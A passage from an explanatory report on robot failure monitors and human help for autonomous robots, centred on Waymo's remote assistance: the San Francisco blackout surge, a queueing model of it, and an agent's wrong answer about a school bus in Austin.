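Both monitors performed close to chance on the second set, where identical objects are in different places and the instruction specifies which one to move. A robot that smoothly picks up the wrong bowl might show neither unusual activations nor the signs of failure that SAFE was trained to detect, though the researchers did not sort the failures by cause.

SentryVLA also tries to prevent failures. Like UPS, it draws ten candidate movements from the policy, but it then carries out the one it estimates is closest to what a human demonstrator would have done. This raised success on the set with different objects from 56% to 73%, while picking one of the ten at random gave 57%. On a physical arm that had to move a bottle near a cup, success rose from 47% to 70% under changed lighting and from 43% to 63% in a cluttered scene, with 30 trials in each condition.

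Conformal prediction has little to do with this gain, because it adds the same correction to every candidate's estimate and so doesn't affect which movement the robot chooses. Its guarantee limits how far a randomly drawn candidate is likely to be from the demonstrator's movement. Lyu and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds once the system has picked the candidate with the lowest estimate, and that it doesn't cover a whole attempt.

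They also tested the pause on the physical arm by placing the object beyond its reach. Without the monitor, the arm kept stretching in all 20 trials until its built-in safety system stopped it. With the monitor, the arm paused before that point in 16 of 20 trials. Every attempt was bound to fail, so the trials do not measure how often the monitor would stop an arm that was about to succeed near the limit of its reach.

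## Robotaxis that call for help: remote assistance and the San Francisco power failure

In the INSIGHT experiments, Karli and colleagues tested only whether the robot called for help at the right moments, so nobody answered its calls. A robot in everyday use needs a helper who is free to respond and gives the right answer. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, runs driverless cars that send questions to remote workers. During a power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars sent questions at once that the workers could not keep up. About three weeks later, in Austin, a worker gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

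### CoBot and the people in the building

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, which began work in 2009, guided visitors and delivered messages in office buildings. They had no arms, so they could not press elevator buttons. The Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots* calls the solution "symbiotic autonomy", in which the robot asks people for help with whatever it cannot perceive, do or work out by itself.

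The first CoBot estimated its position from WiFi signal strength and asked a person for help when it was unsure. In *An effective personal mobile robot agent through symbiotic human-robot interaction*, Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso (2010) tested it as a visitor's companion, with different amounts of human help. The visitor needed the robot as a guide and was on hand to answer its questions.

A robot on its own errand has no companion to ask for help. People in the building were often willing to help, but their work limited when they could, and whoever was free was not always near the elevator. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso therefore argued that a robot should plan for these limits and go to occupied offices to find someone.

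A car that waits for help in an intersection blocks everybody behind it, unlike a CoBot waiting by an elevator, which mostly delays its own errand. Waymo therefore pays people to be available around the clock.

### What a Waymo car asks

Waymo's software does the driving, but in ambiguous situations it can send a question to a remote worker, whom Waymo calls an agent. In the example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the question is which lane an unusual arrangement of traffic cones is meant to close. The agent sees live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The agent can answer the question, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a suggested path.

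Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the limits of the remote agents' job in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). Agents respond to requests rather than watching cars for trouble. The system sends each request to a free agent certified for that type of question, who then returns to a common pool. Agents cannot steer or brake, and the car can reject their advice. In one recorded case, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

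In one partial exception, if a car has stopped in a lane of a high-speed road, a specially trained agent can make it move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

McNamara says agents answer the car's requests in "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps assessing the scene while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

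### About 70 agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Its fleet had 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent, though some cars are always off the road and not every agent can take every question. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week. About half of the agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The fleet has since passed 4,000 cars, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

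Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars ask for help or how often an answer changes what a car does. In the letter, McNamara calls these figures trade secrets and argues that the number of requests is not very informative, since the cars resolve most of them themselves. He also says that requests per mile have fallen over time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that Markey put the same questions to seven companies and that all of them refused to give a frequency.

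Without these figures, nobody outside the company can calculate a help rate like those Ren and colleagues published for KnowNo, or tell how many of the questions were necessary. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program and found that it followed the industry's guidance. McNamara says the audit covered training, daily operations and whether agents only advise the cars. He does not mention a test of how the program would handle a surge in requests.

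### The evening of 20 December

A substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the answer.

According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began bringing cars back to their depots because of power failures at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood at dark intersections until an agent got to them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. At a city hearing in March, reported by The Voice of San Francisco,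 Waymo's Chinmay Jain attributed the trouble to the scale of the blackout combined with the cars' caution at fully dark signals.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. The filing counts stops, and one car could stop several times, although some reports of the hearing mention over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Not all the stops happened at dark traffic lights, and congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some.

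The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). So even if every long stop was at a dark signal, there were over four crossings for each of those stops.

But at least three of the cars hindered emergency services, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026). One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also tied up Waymo's hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

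In an interview with Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, called the outage a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. When the cars were unsure, they stopped and asked for help, which is roughly what Waymo had built them to do. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that in an earthquake or a large fire, hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews.

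### How a queue gets out of hand

An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and an agent takes 30 seconds to answer each request. One agent can answer 120 requests an hour, so twelve agents can answer 1,440, more than the 1,000 that arrive.

If the power fails and each car then requests help six times an hour, 6,000 requests arrive every hour. The backlog grows by 6,000 − 1,440 = 4,560 requests an hour, or 76 a minute.

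It cannot keep growing that fast if a waiting car stands still and asks nothing more. With *W* cars waiting, only 1,000 − *W* are driving and able to run into another dark light. If time is in hours, the number of waiting cars changes at the rate

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = 6\,(1000 - W) - 1440$$

After ten minutes, about 480 cars are waiting. The number levels off at 760, where new requests arrive exactly as fast as the agents answer them. From then on, a car drives for an average of 10 minutes and then waits for about 32. The same calculation for other conditions gives:

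| Agents | Requests per car per hour of driving | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | about 8 | about 30 seconds |
| 12 | 2 | 280 | 12 minutes |
| 12 | 6 | 760 | 32 minutes |
| 24 | 6 | 520 | 11 minutes |

Twelve agents can avoid a lasting backlog as long as each car requests help fewer than about 1.4 times an hour. At higher rates, waits grow quickly. During the blackout, doubling the staff would still leave half the fleet stopped. Keeping up would take about 50 agents, who would have little to do on an ordinary day.

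Such a surge barely shows in the average help rate. If the blackout lasts two hours in a 30-day month, the month's average rises from 1 request per car per hour to at most 1.014. The help rates for KnowNo and most of the other systems in earlier sections are also averages, from tests in which each robot asked independently of any others. Cars in a fleet run the same software in the same city, so a single event can make hundreds of them unsure at the same time, and their requests can overwhelm the helpers even if the help rate is right on average.

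The agents' work can also grow faster than the number of requests. Suppose that on a normal day the cars resolve nine out of ten questions before anybody answers, so 1,000 requests need only 100 answers. If the cars instead wait for a person every time, as they do when they request confirmation at a dark traffic light, all 1,000 need answers. Waymo has not published the real proportions, but a pool of agents that is large enough only because cars resolve most questions themselves would be especially vulnerable when the cars have to wait for answers.

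### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the requests had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it mainly tried to reduce their number. The filing describes a system for marking a region as blacked out, so that cars there can account for the dark signals and send fewer requests. Waymo also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend the service.

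The company has given less detail about its staff. At the hearing, its representatives said they could now bring in more people during major incidents, but KQED reports that they gave no numbers. According to SFCTA, they also described a new way to prioritize problems. This could let staff help a car that is blocking a fire engine before they answer dozens of routine confirmation requests. Since July 2026, California law has required robotaxi companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

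The cars now ask for help less often and cross more dark intersections on their own judgment. This gives up some safety if agents had often stopped cars from making mistakes, but if they had nearly always answered "go ahead", the questions mostly added delay. The figures that Waymo withheld from Markey, on how often an answer changes a car's plan, would help show which was the case.

Other companies described different precautions in their replies to Markey. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tracks how busy its helpers are and will take cars out of service if the helpers cannot keep up, which reduces the number of cars that can ask for help. Waymo suspended its service only after its queue of requests had grown. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request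 for Information*). Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection, but a car waiting in a long queue for help may still be connected, and pulling over is hard from the middle of a jammed intersection.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, sees the outage as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

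### A wrong answer about a school bus

Prompt answers can also be wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. The bus, on the other side of the road, had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on an undivided road like this one.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes what followed in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles drove past the bus, and the Waymo sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No" after a fourth vehicle had passed. The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed,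 but there were no collisions.

The car stopped correctly and asked a sensible yes-or-no question, but a trained agent answered it wrongly in ordinary daylight, and the car broke the law as a result. KnowNo's guarantee about completed tasks assumes that the person answers correctly, and here that assumption failed.

The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delayed the video. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, so was not one of the overseas workers whose licenses Markey criticises in his report. A slow connection also seems unlikely, because Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and the bus's arms were out from before the question until after the car had passed.

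The incident also reveals a weakness in the assurance that a car can reject bad advice. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer about something its software could not confidently determine, such as whether the bus was loading children. A more cautious design could treat a remote assistant's "no" as one piece of evidence and keep the car waiting as long as its cameras still detected something that looked like a stop arm.

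Waymo's trouble with school buses comes from its software as well as from helpers' mistakes. By December 2025, Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six. That month, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars to fix a software defect that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then pass it. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

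Waymo measures its agents' correctness and speed. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain before returning to work. This may prevent later mistakes, but it can't correct one that a car has already acted on.

A second opinion could catch some errors in time. Suppose an agent wrongly clears a car to pass a school bus in 2% of cases (an invented figure). If two agents had to clear the car, and their mistakes were independent, the rate would fall to 0.04%. In practice it would fall by less, because both agents would see the same video, and an unclear view could mislead them both. Each question would also occupy two agents instead of one. That would be worthwhile for school buses, where a wrong answer could kill a child and a few more seconds of waiting would do almost no harm. If Waymo had applied the same rule to every dark traffic light in San Francisco,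 the queue would have grown even faster.
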